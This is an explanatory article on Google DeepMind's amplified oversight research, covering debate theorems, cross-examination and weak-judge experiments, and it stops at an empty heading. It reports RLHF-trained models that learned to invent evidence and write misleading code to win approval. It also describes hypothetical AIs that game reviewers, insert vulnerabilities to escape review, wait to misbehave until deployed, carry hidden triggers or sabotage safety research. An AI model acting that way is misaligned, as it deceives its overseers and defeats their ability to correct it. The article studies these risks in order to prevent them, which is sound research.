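# Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight Research: Debate Proofs and Weak-Judge Experiments

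## What is amplified oversight, and what problem does it address?

Amplified oversight, which other researchers often call "scalable oversight", is Google DeepMind's name for methods that use AI systems to help people judge AI outputs they could not judge alone. Developers train today's AI models partly on people's judgments of their outputs, and those judgments become less reliable as the outputs become harder to check. To address this problem, DeepMind researchers prove theorems about debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. They also run experiments to measure how well weaker models and people judge stronger models.

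*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of Google DeepMind's thinking. It is a research plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

### Training on human ratings

A language model that has only learned to predict text is an unreliable assistant. Developers could write good answers for it to copy, but this is expensive, and people can choose between two answers more quickly than they can write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses people's judgments of the model's outputs. First, people rate the outputs or choose between pairs of them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because having people judge every output would cost too much. Finally, they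 train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

This loop measures whether raters would approve of an answer, not whether the answer is right, so it works to the extent that raters approve of right answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval of a model's outputs can diverge from their correctness. They put two language models, of about seven billion parameters each, through RLHF. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but the share of correct outputs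 barely rose. With one of the two reward models, the evaluators' error rate on the reading questions climbed from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The reading model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programming model had learned to write less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests but was still partly wrong. The programming result is partly due to the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings for programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward after a pilot in which evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests per program, so it was a fair approximation of what hurried people check.

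These are small models by the standards of 2026, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But extra time helps only a rater who can eventually follow the output. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that even Go experts did not at first recognise as good. Raters in that position could easily mark down a brilliant move, and a program that learned from their ratings would stop playing it. Unreliable ratings can therefore penalise good work that looks strange as well as reward bad work that looks good.

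### A contract of several thousand pages

Shah and colleagues illustrate amplified oversight with a legal contract. Suppose developers want to train an AI to write long, complex contracts, and it produces one that runs to several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it achieves what the clients wanted, so rating this single output would be prohibitively expensive. Now suppose a second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, points to a few lines. A person can compare those lines with what the clients asked for and decide fairly quickly whether they contain a real flaw.

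The second AI does the difficult part of the job, which is finding the flaw. The person still decides what counts as a flaw, because that depends on what people want. But the second AI might flag sound lines and argue persuasively that they are flawed, and a person who has read only ten lines out of several thousand pages may be unable to tell. Debate is an attempt to solve this problem.

### The definition and its two conditions

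Shah and colleagues define the aim of amplified oversight as making a person's feedback on an AI system's output as good as it would be if that person understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

The two conditions address separate failings. A lawyer who does not know that a clause deep in the contract cancels a promise on the first page lacks a reason that the AI had. Another lawyer might know about both clauses and still approve the contract because it is late, or because the document is long and looks thorough. Psychologists have documented many such biases, and Shah and colleagues list several that could distort ratings, including a tendency to favour answers that match the rater's own beliefs. They also concede that some of an AI's reasons may be impossible to put briefly into words, for instance when its behaviour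 reflects a statistical pattern across a huge dataset. Such reasons are hard to explain to the overseer.

The definition is a less ambitious version of a principle called *informed oversight*. In DeepMind's usage, a system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. Developers could therefore rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs and always correctly endorsed those outputs. "Knew" here covers anything in the system or its training that shaped the output, including habits the system could not describe, much as a person can have unconscious biases. It excludes facts that never reached the system. If an AI jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody had told it about the funeral, Shah and colleagues count the result as a mistake and look to other safety measures to prevent it.

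Informed oversight of everything a system might ever do is very hard to achieve. Amplified oversight aims for the same quality of judgement on a single input-output pair, such as a request and the contract that the AI wrote in response.

This narrowing also explains the name. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) write in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of their team's work, that the research community often says "scalable oversight", but they prefer "amplified" because the work does not necessarily include scaling to large numbers of situations, as monitoring a deployed system would. One good judgement may be slow and costly. In the 2025 plan, cheaper AI judges handle the large number of cases and seek further guidance when they are unsure.

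### What better ratings cannot fix

Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources, and amplified oversight targets only one of them. *Specification gaming* is behaviour that scores well on a flawed training signal but is not what the designers wanted. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system that behaved acceptably in training pursues an unwanted goal in situations unlike those it was trained on.

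One of their scenarios shows both. An AI writes software, human programmers review it, and the AI earns reward according to how many of its proposed changes are adopted. It learns to take shortcuts where the reviewers are unlikely to notice, which is specification gaming. Better oversight is the direct remedy, because a reviewer who understood every reason behind the code would see the shortcut and withhold the reward.

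Suppose the reviewers become that good. An AI that wants to write good code and an AI that wants to get its changes into use will behave identically in training, because the reviewers approve only good code. Even perfect ratings can't distinguish them. Later, when the developers trust the system, give it more permissions and review it less, the AI that wants its changes used might insert a vulnerability that lets it deploy code with no review. Shah and colleagues wrote in their 2024 summary that amplified oversight would not clearly be enough for alignment even if it worked perfectly. The company plans to address the remaining problem through other work, such as training on a wider range of situations and monitoring after release.

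### Debate in its simplest form

The critic that might lie about the contract needs a second critic to check it, but that one might lie too and need a third, with no obvious end. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed turning this regress into a game. Two copies of a model see the same question, give opposing answers, and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which copy gave the most useful true information. Only one copy can win, and training pushes each to raise its own chance of winning.

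They illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side gives up because it has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind.

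The judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaskan summers. The debaters pursue a single line of argument to its end, which keeps the debate short enough for a person to follow. If both debaters play well, each makes its strongest move at every turn, so the outcome of that one line is evidence about the arguments they left out. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice watching two strong Go players. The novice can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

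The approach depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the contract case, a debater that attacks a sound clause will lose easily if its opponent can show the judge why the clause is sound. If lying is easier than exposing lies, the game rewards liars. Irving and colleagues treated whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. They also expected debate to be used mainly in training, after which a system that had learned to win honestly could answer the question directly.

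### Where the idea came from

Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote that proposal at OpenAI. Later in 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind published a related one, *recursive reward modelling*, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It extends the training of reward models on a user's feedback to tasks whose results the user can't evaluate alone. Helper agents are trained on simpler tasks that the user can evaluate, then help the user evaluate a harder task, and the process repeats. The method assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as finding it, but suggested that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. The method resembles iterated amplification, another 2018 proposal, which builds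 a training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed both methods among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. DeepMind's 2025 plan focuses mainly on debate.

### Two standards for an oversight method

The stricter of the two standards for such a method is a *worst-case guarantee*, a proof that the method works against any strategy a dishonest system could use, given stated assumptions. To get one, a theorist models the judge as a procedure with limited computing time and the debaters as players with stated powers, then shows that the honest player wins whatever the dishonest player tries. Such a proof covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet, and work on it can start before superhuman systems exist.

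Critics of the method's assumptions include some of its own proponents. Irving and colleagues called their arguments from complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve, "analogies only". In 2024 Shah and colleagues objected to results about optimal debaters, arguing that a perfect AI's ability to refute a lie doesn't matter if the AIs people actually train can't refute it.

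More recent criticism concerns the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal analyses of debate define correctness by the human judgements they rely on, so an error that people make every time counts as correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even perfect fact-checking would not stop a debater from influencing the judge's conclusion through how it frames true statements.

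The other standard, *empirical adequacy*, is less strict and requires only that a method work in realistic tests on the systems at hand. The experimenter needs questions with known answers, a judge weaker than the debaters, and evidence that the judge does better with the method than without it. Leike and colleagues argued similarly for a solution that suffices in practice, pointing out that physicists know enough to fly to the moon even though they have yet to unify gravity with the other forces. They considered complete trust in an AI system both impossible and unnecessary.

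Nobody can yet test how well a person judges an AI that is superhuman in all areas. Experimenters imitate the gap in ability by hiding a text from the judge or using a weaker model as the judge, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that both methods distort it. Hiding a text only deprives the judge of information, whereas a future AI may also reason better than its judge. A weak model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. It may also be a bad substitute for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. A deceptive system could also recognise that it is being tested, pass, and then behave differently elsewhere.

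DeepMind's researchers work towards both standards without waiting for either to be fully met. This can be read as a middle course between demanding worst-case proof and accepting whatever works in tests, though they don't call it that. Shah and colleagues describe the choice largely as a matter of timing, between approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready when AGI arrives and empirical ones that will be ready sooner, "but with rough edges".

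## Why does DeepMind's 2025 approach rely on both proofs and experiments?

Most of Shah and colleagues' case for pursuing proofs and experiments together follows from their explicit assumptions about when powerful AI will arrive, how far it will surpass people and how suddenly it will do so. A developer needs some view on these questions to choose between a method whose proof may come too late and a rougher method that is ready now.

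### Acting before the evidence is in

For most risks from a new technology, Shah and colleagues favour "observe and mitigate": release the technology in stages, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong. This approach doesn't work for harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity, because they must be prevented before the first case occurs. They point to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that nuclear weapons might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis.

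However, researchers who take precautions before the evidence is in may spend years on a defence that turns out to be unworkable or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. They respond by working now on risks that could arise from foreseeable improvements to current AI, and postponing the rest until more is known.

DeepMind wants work on amplified oversight done now, and intends it for AI systems with concepts or abilities that unaided people don't easily understand. It accepts that the theoretical obstacles are serious in the worst case, but thinks an overseer has enough advantages to supervise a *moderately* stronger system, even if the same methods would fail against a superintelligence. It postpones work on superintelligence and on *goal drift*, in which a system's aims change because it reasons its way to new concepts while in use. In early 2025, DeepMind judged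 that AI reasoning was much too weak for goal drift, and advised developers to keep checking how well AI systems pick up new skills in case that changed.

### From assumptions to methods

Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep building the most capable AI systems roughly as they do now, by scaling up computation and data and relying on learning and search. A system built this way needs a signal of which actions are good, which amplified oversight is meant to provide. If progress by these methods stalled, the plan would be much less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a very different method took over, such as copying human brains into software, Shah and colleagues would have to rethink the plan from the start.

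Shah and colleagues also see no reason for AI to stop improving once it matches the best people. In 2024 the top chess program had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which implies an expected win rate of 98.8% for the program. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than the most capable scientists. These are narrow tasks, but the researchers looked for an argument that general ability must level off at the human maximum and found none. Supervision gets harder as the gap between overseer and system widens, so for sufficiently powerful systems they want AI to do part of the overseeing rather than rely on people alone.

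The plan favors methods that fit current training because powerful AI systems could arrive soon. Shah and colleagues are very uncertain about the date but find 2030 plausible. The forecasts they review vary widely. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming human workers at every task by 2061, while those surveyed in 2023 gave the same chance by 2047. Shah and colleagues therefore want an "anytime" approach, with measures that developers could put in place at short notice. This excludes foundational research that may take many years to produce results, though they think it is worth funding and might eventually provide more safety.

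Theory about debate applies to existing models because developers can already have two language models argue in front of a judge. A theorist who finds a flaw in the rules of debate can propose better ones without waiting for someone to invent a new kind of AI.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Shah and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will accelerate AI research. They illustrate it with a growth model from economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort that goes into improving it. The model gives the growth rate of *A* as

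(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = θ · *A*^(−β) · *I*^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress extra effort buys, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as earlier ones accumulate. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Research effort then depends on how efficient the software is, so *I* = *cA*. Substituting this gives

d*A*/d*t* = θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

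If λ is greater than β, the exponent is greater than 1 and growth is hyperbolic. Each improvement speeds up the next so much that, in the model, efficiency becomes infinite in finite time. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but it could be extremely fast on the way.

Whether λ exceeds β is unclear. Erdil and colleagues (2024), whose work Shah and colleagues rely on, estimated the ratio of λ to β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other fields, including computer vision, their median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also overestimates growth by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by keeping the number of computers fixed.

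If something like this happened, developers would have very little time to notice and respond to a problem. Safety research would have to speed up too, with AI doing much of it.

### Approximate continuity

Experiments on current models are useful for planning only if the next models are not too different. Shah and colleagues therefore assume *approximate continuity*, meaning that general AI capability does not jump far when compute and research effort grow gradually. Capability could still grow quickly in calendar time. In the growth model, efficiency can rise sharply within weeks and still increase smoothly with research effort.

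Assuming that capability won't leap without warning, developers can test an oversight method on each generation of models, see where it starts to fail and repair it before the next. They only have to show that it works for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable systems. If capability could leap without warning, developers would learn little about future models from testing current ones, and they would need something much closer to a worst-case guarantee.

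Shah and colleagues' approach can tolerate a sudden gain in capability if it happens rarely, stays within a narrow skill and doesn't take a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step. They reason that the harms they worry about require complex plans, so a model that suddenly excels at one part of a plan will probably still be limited by its ability at the other parts.

Shah and colleagues draw some of their evidence from the history of technology. Grace and colleagues (2021) searched for sudden leaps on measures that people were trying to improve. They found several that equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but given how extensive the search was, Grace concluded that the base rate for a leap in AI was fairly low. Shah and colleagues attribute this to how large fields divide their work. When thousands of researchers work on many parts of a problem,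 overall progress is usually still limited by the other parts after a breakthrough on one.

AI performance improves more predictably on broad collections of tests than on single tasks. Owen (2024) forecast scores on such collections across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error rate across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute of the model they were forecasting. On some single tasks, larger models do no better than smaller ones until, at some size, performance rises abruptly, which researchers call *emergence*. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring above 90% and found only a few. GPT-3 did it on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 did it on a task whose designers had chosen it because language models did badly on it.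 Both jumps accompanied a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training compute.

How a task is scored can make progress look more abrupt than it is. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If it gets each step right half the time, independently, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it will succeed about a third of the time, and at 99% about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that many reported cases of emergence looked smoother when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with more gradual ones. But Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, and that researchers may identify the smoother measure only after the jump.

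These findings support continuity more strongly for broad ability than for any particular skill. This is a problem for debate, which depends on particular skills, such as persuading a judge of something false. An error of 20 points is also large for a developer who needs to know whether the next model will have that skill.

Most of this evidence comes from models released by 2024. Checking the assumption against newer models requires comparing their performance with inputs such as compute and research effort, rather than only charting scores by date. If benchmark scores rise from almost nothing to almost perfect within months, developers may only have increased those inputs just as steeply, or the benchmark may test a narrow skill. A steady rise in a broad index would not be conclusive either, since an average can mask a leap in one dangerous ability. Developers don't always disclose their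 inputs, and Shah and colleagues had to use outside estimates of the compute behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Performance can also jump without any change in the inputs to training. In *45*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan interviewed Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the 2025 paper's assumptions. Albanie noted that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, uses tasks that require little background knowledge. A new employee may need a long time to get to know a project. A model might absorb the same material almost at once, but people rarely give models all of it. Albanie suggested that performance on some tasks might rise if they did, though he wasn't sure. The 2025 paper similarly warns that someone outside the company might find a new prompting technique that greatly improves a model already in public use, giving users abilities that had never been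 through safety testing.

### Why debate comes first

DeepMind's amplified oversight work focuses mainly on debate because researchers can already study it with both proofs and experiments. Theorists can look for flaws in a set of debate rules before any superhuman debater exists. Experimenters can test how actual models and judges behave under those rules, because language models can now argue in ordinary language and produce answers that non-experts, and sometimes experts, struggle to check.

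The experiments are harder to run than ordinary training on human ratings. Debaters have to learn over several turns, with an enormous range of possible strategies, and judges have to weigh opposing arguments instead of rating one answer. People can reason well enough to judge debates but have limited patience, while model judges may need considerable extra training. Shah and colleagues also note that the questions must be too hard for ordinary ratings to do just as well, but easy enough that current models can debate them usefully enough for training to get started.

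The main alternative DeepMind considers is *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers train a strong model on an overseer's judgments, which they expect to contain errors. They adjust the training process, for example by changing the objective or the model's architecture, so that the model learns what the overseer meant instead of copying the mistakes. Similarly, a bright pupil can learn correct arithmetic from a teacher who makes occasional mistakes, by working out the rule behind most of the answers. But if the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the pupil may take it for part of the rule.

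Shah and colleagues are less hopeful about this approach because nobody understands well enough how such adjustments affect what a model learns. They doubt developers can control generalisation "to the degree necessary to rely on the oversight scheme". They say they expect more from improving the judgments themselves because they believe in debate's theoretical properties. Their preference for debate therefore depends partly on the proofs, and it would weaken if the proofs turned out to have little relevance to real models.

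Related work shows how training can select the wrong feature. Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to extract a model's knowledge without human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks inside the model for a feature that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. A feature that tracked truth would meet this requirement, but Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that arbitrary features could meet it equally well, and that in practice the method found whichever feature was most prominent in the data.

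Choosing debate does not free DeepMind from the problem of generalisation. Even perfect judgments in training would leave goal misgeneralisation unsolved.

### The two lines of defence

DeepMind's plan deals with this by combining amplified oversight with other measures. It aims to train a model that pursues the intended goals, and to limit the harm if that fails. Amplified oversight provides the judgments used in training. Albanie told Filan that these would probably be extremely expensive, so developers would want to get as much as possible out of each one.

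*Robust training* then extends the good behaviour to new situations. Developers find or create inputs on which the model is likely to fail, and train it to behave well on those too. Some inputs may be impossible to create. Shah and colleagues describe a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it is given the prime factors of a certain very large number. Anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying, but finding them may be beyond any available computer, so testers could never trigger the bad behaviour. One possible remedy is to alter the model's internal activity so that it responds as if it had received the factors.

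The other line of defence, borrowed from computer security, is to treat the model like an employee who might be working against the developer. Developers restrict its access to what each task requires, run it in an isolated environment and log what it does. Amplified oversight is also used here, as the most careful check on cases that low-compute AI monitors flag as suspicious.

With these other layers in place, developers can more easily accept an imperfect oversight method, because a monitor or an access restriction may still stop a harmful action that slips past the judge in training. This works only if the layers miss different things, so Shah and colleagues recommend that monitoring not repeat the techniques used in training. Yet debate could be used in both. A style of argument that deceives the judge during training might deceive it again when a monitor refers a case, and the second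 check would then add very little. A theorem that rules out a whole class of deceptive arguments would help in both training and monitoring.

Developers also need to align a model, rather than only contain it, if they want it to help with later safety work. Shah and colleagues hope that each aligned model will help align its successor, a process they call *bootstrapping*. A misaligned model might sabotage that research even under tight restrictions, and the sabotage could be hard to detect.

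### Can tests on current models tell us about much stronger ones?

Even if honest debaters had won in every experiment so far, they might still lose once debaters became far more capable than their judges. Refuting a lie could be easier than telling one at today's level of ability but harder at a higher level, so a favourable trend might not continue. Taken to its conclusion, this objection implies that no result from current systems could show that debate will work for much stronger ones.

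Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, discussed a broader version of this problem in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. They explored why success in aligning current systems is not strong evidence about superhuman ones. Shah still considers catastrophic misalignment unlikely, though plausible.

The proofs offer a partial answer because they don't extrapolate from test scores. They describe games in which honesty is a winning strategy, given certain assumptions about what the players can compute. They don't require debaters to value the truth, because a debater that aims only to win has a reason to be honest if honesty wins. But honesty may not be the only winning strategy, and training may never produce the strategies in the proofs. The proofs also assume that the judge is trying to reach the right verdict. That is a fair assumption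 about most people, but if the judge is an AI, its developers must first establish that it isn't misaligned.

Filan asked Albanie how developers could keep testing and repairing their methods if AI research accelerated sharply. Albanie's answer, which relies on continuity, was that they would keep measuring how good the models were at research and estimate how far ahead their existing safety measures would hold. These reviews would have to become more frequent as progress sped up. Filan imagined a review every three days and then every day and a half, which would be too fast for human researchers. Albanie agreed that AI would then have to do much of the safety work, and said developers would have to stop if they couldn't become confident enough in that arrangement.

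This is an improvement because it replaces a single extrapolation from a 2025 model to a superintelligence with many smaller ones. But the last step in Albanie's answer depends on developers' willingness to stop, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that restraint by some developers may achieve little if a careless competitor moves ahead quickly.

The small steps also have to be measurable. To check a judge's verdict, experimenters need questions whose answers they can establish independently, and these will become scarcer as AI surpasses the people who write the tests. Behaviour can also change abruptly even while ability grows smoothly. A deceptive system might wait to misbehave until it has compelling evidence that it is in real use, which Shah and colleagues call a *treacherous turn*. Testing each generation might not reveal such a system. A worst-case proof could in principle cover its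 arguments in a debate, if the proof's assumptions held for the debaters and the judge.

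## What do the early debate theorems prove?

The early debate theorems prove that, in certain games, a judge with little time gets correct answers from debaters with far more computing power, provided the debaters play well. They come from complexity theory, which measures difficulty by how much time or memory a computer needs as problems get larger. Irving and colleagues proved the first in 2018, for debaters with unlimited computation. A 2023 protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, limits how much the honest debater has to compute.

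### A judge with limited time

In the 2018 model, an algorithm called *H* stands in for the human judge. It reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. It must run in *polynomial time*, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists use this as a rough definition of a feasible calculation. For an input of length 100, an algorithm whose running time is the square of the length takes 10,000 steps, while one whose running time is 2 to the power of the length takes more than 10^30, too many for any computer to finish.

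Later theorems also give the judge an *oracle*, a black box that answers a query in one step. The oracle represents human judgement, and nobody can write down the rule behind its answers.

In this theory, a protocol succeeds if the truth wins under *optimal play*, meaning that each debater always makes the move that gives it the best chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues used this model to compare forms of supervision. A judge who answers a question *q* alone computes *H*(*q*), and can handle only the problems in the class P, those solvable in polynomial time. If an AI proposes a solution *x* and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle the larger class NP. This includes problems like large sudoku grids, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Now suppose a second AI may object to the solution. Alice wants the judge to output 1, and Bob, who makes the objection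 *y*, wants 0. Alice can win if some solution survives every possible objection:

∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

The symbols mean "there is an *x* such that for every *y*". Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the judge handle problems that are believed to be harder. The theorem states that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in *PSPACE* there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

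PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and counting exactly how many primes lie below 2^*n*. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

### Why one line of argument is enough

If each debater can choose among ten statements at every turn, a six-turn debate can go a million different ways. The judge reads only one of them, which can be enough because each debater anticipates the other's replies. On the last turn, Bob will make a statement that leads the judge to output 0, if there is one. One turn earlier, Alice can foresee this and avoid every statement to which Bob has a winning reply. Repeating this reasoning back to the first turn shows which side can force a win. That side can stay in a winning position whatever its opponent does, so the one debate that takes place has the same winner that an analysis of all million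 would find.

But debate works only if the debater with the winning position finds the winning moves. If Alice is right but overlooks her only good reply, the judge will reach the wrong verdict and may notice nothing wrong in the transcript. Irving and colleagues wrote that no practical system can achieve optimal play. They hoped that debaters close to optimal would still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

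The theorist can also choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas developers have to work with people as they are. Irving and colleagues inferred from the theorem that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do in practice. Experiments are needed to find out whether people reach that level.

### Halving a sixteen-step calculation

Many results of this kind rely on repeatedly halving a disputed calculation until only one step is left. For example, a calculation might start with 7 and repeat the same step sixteen times, multiplying by 3 and keeping the last two digits of the result. The correct sequence begins 21, 63, 89, 67 and ends at 47. Alice falsely claims that it ends at 51, and the judge has time for only one multiplication.

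Alice must first state the value after step 8. If the values before and after a stretch of the calculation don't fit together, at least one half contains an error, so Bob picks a half with an error. Alice then states the value in the middle of that half, and they continue.

| Steps in dispute | Alice's claim about the middle | True value | Half that Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | step 8 gives 27 | 27 | 8 to 16 |
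| 8 to 16 | step 12 gives 71 | 87 | 8 to 12 |
| 8 to 12 | step 10 gives 43 | 43 | 10 to 12 |
| 10 to 12 | step 11 gives 29 | 29 | 11 to 12 |

Alice chose 71 for step 12 because it does lead to 51 four steps later. This makes the end of her calculation correct but leaves an error between steps 8 and 12. After four rounds she is committed to the claim that one step takes 29 to 71. The judge multiplies 29 by 3, gets 87 and rules against her. If Alice had told the truth from the start, every half would have been correct, and Bob would have had nothing false to point to.

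Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round. A million steps take about 20 rounds, and 2^100 steps take 100. So the judge can settle disputes about calculations exponentially longer than any it could run. However, Alice has to describe the complete state of the calculation at each midpoint, and the judge has to be able to read it, so the memory a calculation uses limits this kind of debate, not the time it takes.

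Irving and colleagues applied the same method to counting primes. Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and in its lower half, and Bob says which half she has miscounted. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime.

They also found that halving can fail when each step of a simulation involves chance. A dishonest Alice can choose the random events herself and make each step look plausible, even though the outcome as a whole is extremely unlikely. If she claims that 100 coin tosses all came up heads, for example, Bob can't point to any one toss as false. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such a process. This is a serious gap for a theory of oversight, because human judgements vary too.

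### Lies that depend on the path

A liar has another advantage when the subject of a debate is too large to state in full. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very long contract makes the seller pay for a leaking roof. She argues that the seller must pay for any "major defect", and that a leak is a major defect. The contract's definition of "major defect" is spread over hundreds of pages. If Bob attacks her first claim, she can say that the term covers only structural collapse, which the seller must pay for. If he attacks the second, she can say that the term includes leaks. No single definition makes both claims true, but Bob can attack only one, and the judge never hears how Alice would have defended the other. Shah and colleagues call this *path-dependent lying*.

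In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues tested how much it helps a liar not to have to commit to a false digit in advance. The judge was an image classifier that received only the six pixels that the two debaters revealed. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit, but only 74.4% when it did not. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since a liar that hadn't named a digit won if the judge chose any wrong one.

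*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits Barnes and Christiano with a 2020 remedy called *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that has no memory of the debate so far. This is easy with language models because developers can run a second copy or delete the earlier messages from the model's input.

In the contract case, Bob asks such a copy of Alice whether "major defect" includes leaks. The copy doesn't know which of her claims Bob will attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says yes, Bob attacks the claim that the seller pays for every major defect. If it says no, he attacks the claim that a leak is a major defect. If Alice later contradicts her copy, Bob can show the judge both answers. This tactic is much less of a risk to an honest debater, because the true answer is the same on every path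 of the debate.

Cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to *NEXP*. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. It includes all of PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger. Cross-examination helps because it forces a debater's copies to answer as if they were all reading from one fixed document. This document can be far too long to show the judge, who needs to see only the few places where the debaters disagree.

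### An honest debater with limited computing power

Bob could find the error in the sixteen-step calculation because he could do the calculation himself. A calculation with 2^100 steps would take more computation than any real model has, but the PSPACE and NEXP results assume that Bob can do it. If he can't work out which half is false, he has to guess, and Alice's lie may survive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the stricter requirement that the honest debater win using only a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest debater uses an unlimited amount. The judge must also do much less work than the debaters. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge are efficient.

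In the model, the calculation is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some steps consult the oracle. For example, one instruction might be to leave out any study with a clear flaw, and a person has to decide what counts as clear. A debater consults the oracle by predicting what people would say, using what it has learned about human judgement, but when the judge consults it, the developers ask actual people. Only the judge's queries take up human time, so the protocol has to limit them.

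Much of the existing theory on how a weak verifier can check a powerful machine does not apply when there is an oracle. Theorems from the 1990s show that a verifier can do this with a single prover, the machine that argues for an answer. However, those theorems apply to problems with an exact mathematical definition, and they become false once the calculation can consult a black box such as the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by making two provers compete, so that one can show the judge the exact query where the other went wrong.

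If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, the protocol with cross-examination is short:

1. Alice writes out the entire calculation, step by step.
2. Bob points to one step that he claims is wrong, and to the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that one step, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement.

For the calculation above, Alice would write down all sixteen values, Bob would point to step 12, and the judge would multiply 29 by 3. If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the calculation once. If her answer is true and she has followed the instructions, every step will pass the judge's check. This holds however clever the dishonest side is, so the proof can allow that side unlimited computation.

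The judge needs to read very little to decide a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits a judge must read when the debate is about a calculation carried out by a circuit of simple logic gates. The judge reads Bob's pointer to one gate, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates this takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. They also showed that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length. These results again allow both debaters unlimited computation, and they don't measure the effort a person needs to understand what the bits mean.

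### When human judgements vary

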